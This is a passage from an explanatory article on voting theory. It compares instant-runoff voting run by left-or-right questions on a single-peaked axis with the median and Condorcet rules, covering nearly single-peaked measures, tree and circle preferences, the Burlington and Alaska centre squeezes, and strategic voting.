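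Sampling also adds communication, because with sixteen candidates each full ranking takes about 38 bits more than a voter sends in the left-or-right protocol. By the worst-case figures, if 1,070 voters send full rankings, the axis still saves bits over sending names only when there are more than about 16,000 voters. Reusing rankings from an earlier vote of the same kind would avoid the extra bits.

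### Going back to names

The general progressive protocol, in which voters name their next choice, avoids all of these errors. With sixteen candidates, its limit is 2.6 bits per voter higher than the limit for left-or-right questions.

An organiser can also start with left-or-right questions and ask for names later. Asking for names takes the most extra bits early in the count, when the list is long, while a mistake late in the count usually affects more votes. If an election with sixteen candidates switches to names once an elimination leaves four or fewer, the limit is 6.2 bits per voter, only 0.3 more than with left-or-right questions throughout. Every voter who names a candidate after the switch corrects any earlier error in where their vote went, so the only remaining errors are votes that went to the wrong candidate before the switch and stayed there.

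With five candidates or fewer, this combination is simply the general protocol. In the altered election it elects 0.

### Measuring how nearly votes fit

"Almost single-peaked" can mean several things. Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, compare nine ways of measuring the distance between a profile and the nearest single-peaked one. Four ideas are most relevant here:

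- **Deleting voters.** Count the voters who do not fit. *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011) calls them mavericks and shows that in some elections a single one is enough to make it NP-hard to work out how a group could manipulate the result.
- **Deleting candidates.** Count the candidates who have to go before everyone fits. Elkind and colleagues suggest a vote on tax rates in which some people reject 20% on principle because it is the current rate. A variant allows different deletions on each ballot, which suits personal friendships.
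- **Swapping neighbours.** Count how many times two adjacent candidates on a ballot must change places, either in total or on the worst ballot.
- **Adding axes.** Count the extra axes needed so that every voter fits at least one of them.

The next table gives the value of each measure for the altered election on the organiser's axis. It also shows how hard it is to find the best value when the axis is not fixed.

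| Measure | Altered election | Difficulty with no fixed axis | Limits misplaced votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters deleted | 3 | NP-complete | Yes |
| Candidates deleted | 1 | Polynomial time | No |
| Candidates deleted per ballot | 1 | NP-complete | No |
| Swaps in total | 9 | NP-complete | Yes |
| Swaps per ballot | 3 | NP-complete | No |
| Extra axes | 1 | Polynomial time for one, NP-complete for two or more | No |

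In the earlier test of margins, v is the number of misfit voters. The total number of swaps is an upper limit on v, because each swap changes only one ballot. This limit may be far too high, as it is here, where three misfit voters account for nine swaps.

A small number of swaps per ballot guarantees nothing, since every voter might need one. Even one swap on one ballot can decide an election. In the original profile, change one of 4's supporters from 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 0 to 4 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 0. After 1 and 4 are eliminated, the three remaining candidates have six votes each. Candidate 3 loses the tie and 2 wins by 12 to 6, but the protocol still elects 3. Erdélyi and colleagues prove that swaps on a ballot are equivalent to swaps on the axis, so we can also describe this voter as seeing 2 and 3 in the opposite order from everyone else.

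Erdélyi and colleagues show that all the distances can be computed in polynomial time once an organiser has chosen an axis, so the NP-complete problems no longer arise. To count misfit voters, the organiser only has to test each ballot against the axis. For an organiser still looking for an axis, Elkind and colleagues report a fast method that never deletes more than twice as many voters as necessary.

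#### Candidates with no place on the axis

The number of deleted candidates doesn't limit the errors, but one way to avoid them is for the organiser to keep the candidates who don't fit the axis. Suppose there are d of them. When a candidate on the axis is eliminated, each supporter's next choice must be the nearest active candidate on one side or the other, or one of the d, so an answer takes at most log(d + 2) bits. Supporters have to choose from the whole list only when one of the d is eliminated.

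In the altered election, candidate 0 is the only one without a proper place on the axis. The question is "0 or 2?" when 1 is eliminated, "0 or 3?" when 4 is eliminated, and "0 or 2?" again when 3 is eliminated. This method takes 63 bits, only two more than the left-or-right protocol, and elects the correct candidate.

Dey and Misra use the same idea to collect full rankings. For each voter, the organiser sorts the d candidates, uses the axis to find the voter's order of the others, and merges the two lists. This takes O(nm + nd log d) comparison queries for all n voters.

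### Trees

Sometimes voters fit a structure other than a line, such as a tree. Elkind and colleagues point out that it is hard to say whether a party focused on the environment is farther left than one focused on women's rights. Both could branch off a moderate left-wing party, with the centre and the right on its other side. Voters could then rank the two smaller parties in either order and still fit the tree.

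Black's guarantee of a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd still holds if preferences are single-peaked on a tree. Elkind and colleagues give Gabrielle Demange's short proof. Each link in the tree becomes an arrow pointing from the majority's preferred candidate to the other. A tree has no loops, so some candidate beats all of its neighbours. On the path from that candidate to any other, a majority prefers the starting candidate to the next one, and by single-peakedness those voters also prefer it to everyone farther along.

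Left-or-right questions do not carry over so easily to a tree. If the moderate left-wing party is eliminated first, its supporters may next want the environmental party, the women's party or the centre. In general, a voter's next choice is an active candidate connected to the eliminated one by a path that passes only through other eliminated candidates. This is because the candidates the voter ranks at or above that choice form a connected part of the tree, and all of them except that choice have been eliminated.

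Each of these possible next choices lies on a different branch, and each branch contains at least one leaf, meaning a candidate with a single neighbour in the original tree. With ℓ leaves, a later answer therefore takes at most log ℓ bits. A line has two leaves, so a later answer takes at most one bit. For sixteen candidates on a tree with four leaves, the total is at most 7.3 bits per voter, which is closer to the total for naming candidates than to the total for left-or-right questions.

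The number of queries needed to collect full rankings also depends on the number of leaves, ℓ. Dey and Misra prove a tight bound of O(nm log ℓ). Limiting the number of neighbours each candidate has doesn't help. In a complete binary tree no candidate has more than three, but about half the candidates are leaves, so full rankings take as many queries, up to a constant factor, as they would with no structure. The same is true of a star, because a voter whose favourite is the central candidate can rank all the others in any order.

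### Joining the ends into a circle

Voters' preferences can also be single-peaked on a circle. This means that each voter's preferences are single-peaked on the line made by cutting the circle at some point, which can differ between voters. Elkind and colleagues' examples are choosing a weekday for a regular meeting and placing a facility that some people want nearby and others want far away.

Each top segment of such a ranking is an unbroken stretch of the circle, so the next choice is always one of two neighbours, and one bit is still enough to identify it. The only difference for the organiser is that every eliminated candidate's supporters get a question until two candidates are left, because no candidate is at an end. The ceiling of n log m + n/m + … + n/3 bits stays the same because it already allowed for those questions. The number of rankings that fit rises from 2^(m−1) to m·2^(m−2),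 or from 16 to 40 for five candidates.

The altered election fits a circle on which 4 and 0 are neighbours, because every top segment of the ranking 4 ≻ 0 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 is then an unbroken stretch of the circle. When 4 is eliminated, the organiser asks its three supporters to choose between 3 and 0, and all three choose 0. Candidate 0 wins, and the count takes 63 bits.

Rankings that fit a circle can still produce a majority cycle, as ABC, BCA and CAB do. This would be a serious problem for a rule based on head-to-head votes, but left-or-right questions under IRV don't require the absence of cycles. An organiser who plans to use an axis can therefore ask the end candidates' supporters this extra question without increasing the worst-case amount of communication. The question doesn't help with the voter who ranks 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 0, because 4 isn't next to 1 on the circle either.

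## Choosing between elimination and the median candidate

An organiser who trusts the axis enough to ask left-or-right questions could elect the median candidate instead of running IRV. In the election with eighteen voters, both middle peaks are at candidate 2, who beats 0 and 1 by 12 to 6 and beats 3 and 4 by 11 to 7. IRV eliminates 2 and elects 3. It also takes 61 bits over several rounds, while finding the median takes 54 bits in one round.

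The organiser of a left-or-right vote knows after the first round which candidate would beat each of the others, but then asks more questions that may eliminate that candidate. Most of the reasons for doing this apply to public elections, not to the small online votes for which the protocol is practical.

### How the centre gets squeezed

Candidate 2 starts with five votes, more than anyone else, but is eliminated with the same five because all of 1's votes move to 0 and all of 4's move to 3. On a line, a candidate gains votes only when a neighbour is eliminated, and that neighbour's supporters may all prefer the candidate on the other side. Candidates 0 and 3 had no such competition for the votes at the ends.

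*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* uses the standard term "centre squeeze" for a three-candidate race in which a centrist Condorcet winner is eliminated in the first round. Suppose the candidates stand in the order A, B, C and every voter fits that axis. If A or C has a majority of first choices, that candidate is the median candidate and wins under either rule. Otherwise the median candidate is B. If A or C is eliminated first, all their votes move to B, who wins. IRV therefore misses the Condorcet winner exactly when nobody has a majority and the middle candidate comes last.

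IRV can't elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate head-to-head, because that candidate would lose the final round. With three candidates on an axis, the IRV winner is therefore either the Condorcet winner or the runner-up in the majority ranking. The same paper proves that this winner is never the candidate whom the most voters rank last, provided everyone ranks all three. With more candidates, an IRV winner can lose head-to-head to several candidates who were eliminated earlier.

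### Burlington and Alaska

Two American elections are the usual examples. Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by IRV in March 2009, and *BallotRank* (2026) includes it among four notorious American elections. Alaska used IRV in August 2022 to fill a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. The table starts from when three candidates remained.

| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska 2022 |
|---|---|---|
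| Left | Bob Kiss, 2,981 | Mary Peltola, 75,799 |
| Middle | Andy Montroll, 2,554 | Nick Begich, 53,810 |
| Right | Kurt Wright, 3,294 | Sarah Palin, 58,973 |
| Final round | Kiss 4,313, Wright 4,061 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
| Middle against left | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | Begich about 87,900, Peltola about 79,500 |
| Middle against right | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,668 | Begich about 101,200, Palin about 63,600 |

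The head-to-head figures come from the ballots and leave out voters who ranked neither candidate. In both elections, the candidate who would have beaten each rival one-on-one finished last of the three. Burlington's voters repealed IRV the following year.

The axis is an interpretation, but the ballots mostly support it. Among voters who ranked at least two of the three candidates, about 13% in Burlington and 6% in Alaska put the middle candidate last. The median first choice was Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska, so first-choice votes and an agreed axis would have been enough to identify both Condorcet winners.

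Short ballots also affected the Alaskan result. Begich and Palin, both Republicans, together had 60% of the first choices. When Begich was eliminated, 29% of his supporters had ranked Peltola next, and 21% had ranked nobody else.

### How often it happens

Such results are rare in practice. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) covers 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023 and finds that IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 1.1% of those that had one. *BallotRank* finds a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections. In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson identify two further cases that look like a centre squeeze: the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a 2021 council election in Moab, Utah.

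The 1.1% is an average over all kinds of elections, including those in which a candidate won a majority of first choices and IRV could not have gone wrong. It is therefore a poor guide to a close contest among three strong candidates. An organiser expecting such a contest needs to know how likely the middle candidate is to come last.

### What elimination has in its favour

IRV is independent of clones, a property that de Panafieu and colleagues describe as rare among the commonly studied single-winner rules. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another, such as two nearly identical members of the same party. Under plurality, clones split their supporters' votes and may both lose. IRV passes an eliminated clone's votes to the other, so adding a clone cannot turn a win for the group into a loss.

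This is a good argument for IRV over plurality, but not over the median rule. Suppose X is the median candidate and a clone of X enters, with voters' preferences still single-peaked on the axis. X and the clone each beat every other candidate by the same margin as X did before. With an odd number of voters there is still a Condorcet winner, who must be X or the clone. If the clone is of a losing candidate instead, the old winner beats the clone too.

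A more serious argument is that a winner should have enthusiastic supporters. Suppose 50 voters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 50 rank C ≻ B ≻ A, and one puts B first. The median rule elects B, who has one first choice out of 101. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, warn that the public might reject such a result. They point out that in a three-candidate election, IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first choices. Many people would see electing the Condorcet winner in those cases as giving the office to whoever came last.

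Defenders of Condorcet rules can reply that 51 voters prefer B to A and 51 prefer B to C, so electing either A or C overrules a majority. Rankings also don't show how strongly voters feel. A's supporters would cast the same ballots whether they liked B almost as much as A or barely more than C. First choices are a poor substitute for that information because they depend on who else is standing. A popular centrist loses many of them when similar candidates enter on both sides. In the eighteen-voter election, the argument from first choices supports electing candidate 2, who has the most.

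IRV's strongest advantage in public elections may be that it is already in use. Australia and Ireland have used it for about a century, San Francisco has used it since 2004, and Maine and Alaska use it statewide. Election officials have the laws and procedures to run it, and voters know how to fill in the ballot. McCune and colleagues add that nobody can know how candidates and voters would respond to a Condorcet rule until some jurisdiction adopts one. Most of these considerations matter little for a club choosing a chairperson.

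### When elimination keeps extreme candidates out

Supporters also say that IRV favours moderates. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) prove a version of this claim in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*. They assume that a very large electorate is spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and that voters rank candidates purely by distance. If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner does too.

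The proof looks at the moment when only one candidate in the interval, X, is still active.

1. If all the other active candidates are on the same side of X, then X is closer to more than half the voters and wins.
2. If there are candidates on both sides, the nearest ones are to the left of 1/6 and to the right of 5/6, so the gap between them is more than 2/3.
3. X gets the votes from half of that gap, which is more than 1/3 of all votes.
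4. At least three candidates are active, so the one in last place has at most 1/3. X is therefore safe, and remains safe until everyone on one side has gone.

Plurality gives no such protection. Enough extra candidates can split the moderate vote until a candidate almost anywhere on the line wins.

The result also holds when voters are spread unevenly, as long as the two halves of the electorate mirror each other. How much protection voters get depends on how polarised they are.

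| Voters on the line from 0 to 1 | Where the IRV winner must come from |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread | Between 1/6 and 5/6, if anyone stands there |
| Denser towards the centre | Between the points that cut off the outer sixth of voters on each side, if anyone stands there |
| Denser towards the ends, with less than a third of voters below 1/4 | Between c and 1 − c, if anyone stands there, where c = 2(p − 1/4) and a third of voters are below p |
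| More than a third of voters below 1/4 | Outside the central region, if candidates stand far enough out on both sides |

In the last case, IRV shuts out centrist candidates instead of protecting them. Suppose 40% of voters are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, another 40% between 0.8 and 1, and the rest between those two camps. If one candidate stands at or below 1/3 and another at or above 2/3, IRV cannot elect anyone between 1/3 and 2/3. Each wing's last surviving candidate keeps at least a third of the votes, so the centrist candidates are eliminated first.

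Even with evenly spread voters, the guarantee is weak, because the theorem excludes only candidates in the outer sixths, and only if someone more moderate is standing. For example, candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 get 35%, 30% and 35% of first-choice votes. IRV therefore eliminates the median candidate and elects someone with 80% of the voters on one side, even though the median candidate would beat either rival by 65% to 35%.

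IRV can also elect a more extreme candidate than plurality would. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, ties aside, this cannot happen with a symmetric electorate and up to four candidates, but it can with five. If candidates at 0.01 and 1 join the previous three, the centrist leads on first choices with 30% and would win under plurality. IRV first eliminates the two new candidates, whose votes move to the candidates at 0.2 and 0.8, and then eliminates the centrist. The eighteen-voter election follows the same pattern.

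By the same measure, Condorcet rules do much better. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) shows that under these rules the protected region on a line shrinks to the median voter's position, and any candidate exactly there wins. It also shows that IRV has no protected region when voters are spread evenly over a square, a box or any similar shape in more dimensions, though it does have one for some irregular shapes. Of 56 real school friendship networks, 33 probably had a protected region under IRV when voters preferred candidates who were fewer friendships away. These regions covered 95% of the network on average. The pupils outside them tended to be on the fringe, but sometimes a whole community was excluded.

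#### Voters who leave candidates out

All these results assume that voters rank every candidate. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz also assumed this in 2024 when they simulated elections from a large survey of American voters and concluded that Condorcet rules elect much more moderate winners than IRV. McCune and colleagues repeated the simulations with more realistic voter behavior.

They placed each state's voters on a line of length 1, drew candidates at random from those voters and measured how far the winner was from the median voter. The averages over all states, with four candidates and polarised electorates, were as follows.

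| Voters' behaviour | IRV winner | Condorcet winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ballots, exact knowledge of positions | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Voters leave out candidates who are far away | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Also some voters stay at home and others misjudge positions | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

When voters rank only a few candidates, instant-runoff and Condorcet winners are almost equally far from the median voter, mainly because the Condorcet winners become more extreme. A centrist needs second choices from both wings to win head-to-head contests, and short ballots omit many of them. The two rules may still elect different candidates, as they did about 35% of the time in one set of simulations for Michigan, although their winners were about equally far from the median voter on average.

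This is a strong objection to counting head-to-head contests on short ballots, but it does not apply to the median rule on a known axis, because that rule never uses second choices. Leaving out distant candidates doesn't change anyone's favourite, so in the middle row of the table the median rule would still elect winners at an average distance of 0.101. Abstention and mistaken first choices would affect the rule. Its advantage also depends on the voters fitting the axis, as they do by construction in that row.

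McCune and colleagues do not recommend IRV based on these results. They say that other realistic models might restore the gap, and that their cut-off for leaving candidates out is just one of several reasonable choices. In the most realistic version of their model, the Borda and Bucklin rules often elected more moderate winners than either method.

### Strategic voting

On a fixed axis, no voter can gain by misreporting their peak to the median rule. Under IRV, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences in several ways. Ben on the budget committee gained by ranking his second choice first, and some of Palin's supporters in Alaska could have done the same. About 34,000 of them ranked Begich second. If about 2,600 of those voters had ranked him first, Palin would have come last and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

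Voters can also gain by supporting a candidate they want to lose. Take seventeen voters who fit the axis A, B, C.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | A | C |
| 1 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

With honest ballots, C is eliminated first and B beats A by 9 to 8. Suppose two of A's supporters instead submit C ≻ B ≻ A, the reverse of their true ranking. A and C then have six votes each and B has five, so B is eliminated. Four of B's votes move to A, who beats C by 10 to 7, so the two voters get their favourite elected by misreporting their preferences.

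In the same example, extra support can hurt a candidate. If the two ballots for C had been honest, A would have won. If those two voters had then come to prefer A and ranked A first, A would have lost. Under the median rule, B wins in both cases because the ninth of the seventeen peaks is B.

A Condorcet count from full rankings is still somewhat vulnerable to such tactics. McCune and colleagues suggest that if Alaska had used one, Peltola and Palin could each have asked supporters to "bury" Begich by ranking him last regardless of their real preferences, or to rank only their favourite. Palin did ask her supporters to rank only her, and 36% of them complied. McCune and colleagues estimate that about 8,500 more such ballots would have made Peltola the Condorcet winner. Neither tactic is possible with a median ballot, which records only a first choice. Using one with a published axis therefore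 answers the strategic objection to Condorcet counting, but people may dispute the axis.

If the median candidate always wins, candidates also have a reason to move toward the median. McCune and colleagues worry that this could produce a field of nearly identical candidates and discourage others from entering. The problem doesn't arise in votes on budgets, where the options are amounts of money rather than candidates who can change their positions.

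#### Hard to calculate, sometimes

Computer scientists have asked whether voters could work out a successful manipulation even if one exists. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe explain in *The Complexity of Manipulative Actions in Single-Peaked Societies* that this is often easier when votes fit an axis, which removes a barrier to manipulation that some rules seemed to have. But Elkind and colleagues report that Walsh proved in 2007 that manipulating IRV remains NP-hard with three or more candidates when votes have different weights, even if all the votes fit an axis.

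This offers little protection in a small vote, because the proof depends on weighted votes. When votes are equal and the number of candidates is small and fixed, a computer can within a reasonable time try the different ways a group might vote. The example above can be worked out by hand. The effect of false ballots is also easy to calculate under the median rule, but they don't help the voter.

The better evidence for IRV is research, cited by De Panafieu and colleagues, showing that only a small share of profiles are open to manipulation in most settings, and that finding a useful false ballot takes so much thought that people tend to vote sincerely. But a voter who submits a ranking in advance has to guess how the others will vote, and a live protocol removes some of that guesswork.

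#### What the rounds reveal

Walsh notes an earlier finding by Conitzer and Sandholm that asking for preferences in stages creates new opportunities for strategic voting. The first left-or-right question in the eighteen-voter election creates one. Candidates 0 to 4 have 4, 2, 5, 4 and 3 votes. Candidate 1 is eliminated, and the organiser asks 1's two supporters to choose between 0 and 2. Both rank the candidates 1 ≻ 0 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4. If they answer honestly, 3 wins.

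Suppose the organiser has published the counts and one of these voters thinks ahead.

1. If both supporters answer "left", candidate 0 will have six votes and 2 will have five. Candidate 4 will go out next, and the axis sends all three of 4's votes to candidate 3.
2. Candidate 2 will then be last. The winner will be 0 or 3, depending on answers nobody has given yet.
3. If this voter answers "right" instead, 2 will have at least six votes and 0 at most five. After 4, candidate 0 will go out, and the axis sends all of 0's votes to 2.
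4. Candidate 2 will then beat 3 by 11 to 7, whatever the other supporter answers.

An honest answer risks electing the voter's fourth choice, so someone who strongly dislikes candidate 3 may well give the false answer, which guarantees their third choice. Voters can make this forecast because they, like the organiser, can work out from the axis where the votes at the ends will go.

An organiser can make this harder by keeping the counts secret until the end and collecting each round's answers simultaneously, but voters can still tell from the questions who has been eliminated. Collecting full rankings at the start and using the median rule both avoid the problem, because voters answer before seeing any results.

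### Which rule to use

The median is the better choice for numerical options such as a budget, a date or a price. Each voter can name an amount, or find it by binary search, and then leave. An even number of voters requires a tie-breaker or phantom ballot fixed beforehand. IRV works badly for such votes. If five committee members name five different amounts, each amount has one first-choice vote, and the tie-breaking rule determines the first elimination. With a thousand options and fifteen voters, it would determine most of the eliminations.

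A small committee choosing among a few people should collect full rankings and look for a Condorcet winner. This needs no axis, no second round and no more than a few minutes of counting. The committee must choose a fallback in advance, because small votes often have no Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* found one in only 74% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. IRV on the same ballots would be a reasonable fallback. Members who know one another's views can also easily vote strategically, which is a reason to avoid live rounds with published counts.

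Left-or-right questions are impractical in a public election, and an official axis would invite lawsuits, so the realistic choice is between two ways of counting ranked ballots. Where IRV is already law and voters accept it, its failure to elect the Condorcet winner in about one in ninety elections is no urgent reason to replace it. A place writing new rules for a polarised electorate with three strong camps has more reason to elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and run the eliminations only when there isn't. It should expect that it will eventually have to explain why the candidate with the fewest first choices won.

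Left-or-right IRV has a narrower use. It suits an organisation whose rules require IRV and that has eight or more candidates, voters who can stay online, and an axis that past ballots support. If the organisation can change its rules and trusts that axis, electing the median candidate takes less work and is harder to manipulate.

When the axis is doubtful, an organiser who wants IRV should let voters name their next choice. The median candidate, M, may still be a safe choice if its support is broad enough. If at most v of the n voters do not fit the axis, M beats every other candidate head-to-head when more than n/2 + v voters have their peak at M or to its left, and more than n/2 + v have theirs at M or to its right. At most v voters in the second group do not fit, so more than n/2 voters prefer M to any candidate on its left. Likewise, more than n/2 voters in the first group prefer M to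 any candidate on its right.

In Alaska this test would have allowed for more than 18,000 misfits, but only about 8,300 ballots put Begich last. The eighteen-voter election passes the test with one misfit but fails it with the three who rank the candidates 4 ≻ 0 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1. With those three, candidate 2 ties with 0 and beats everyone else, but the left-or-right protocol wrongly elects 3. If an election fails the test, the organiser needs full rankings to find out whether any candidate beats all the others.
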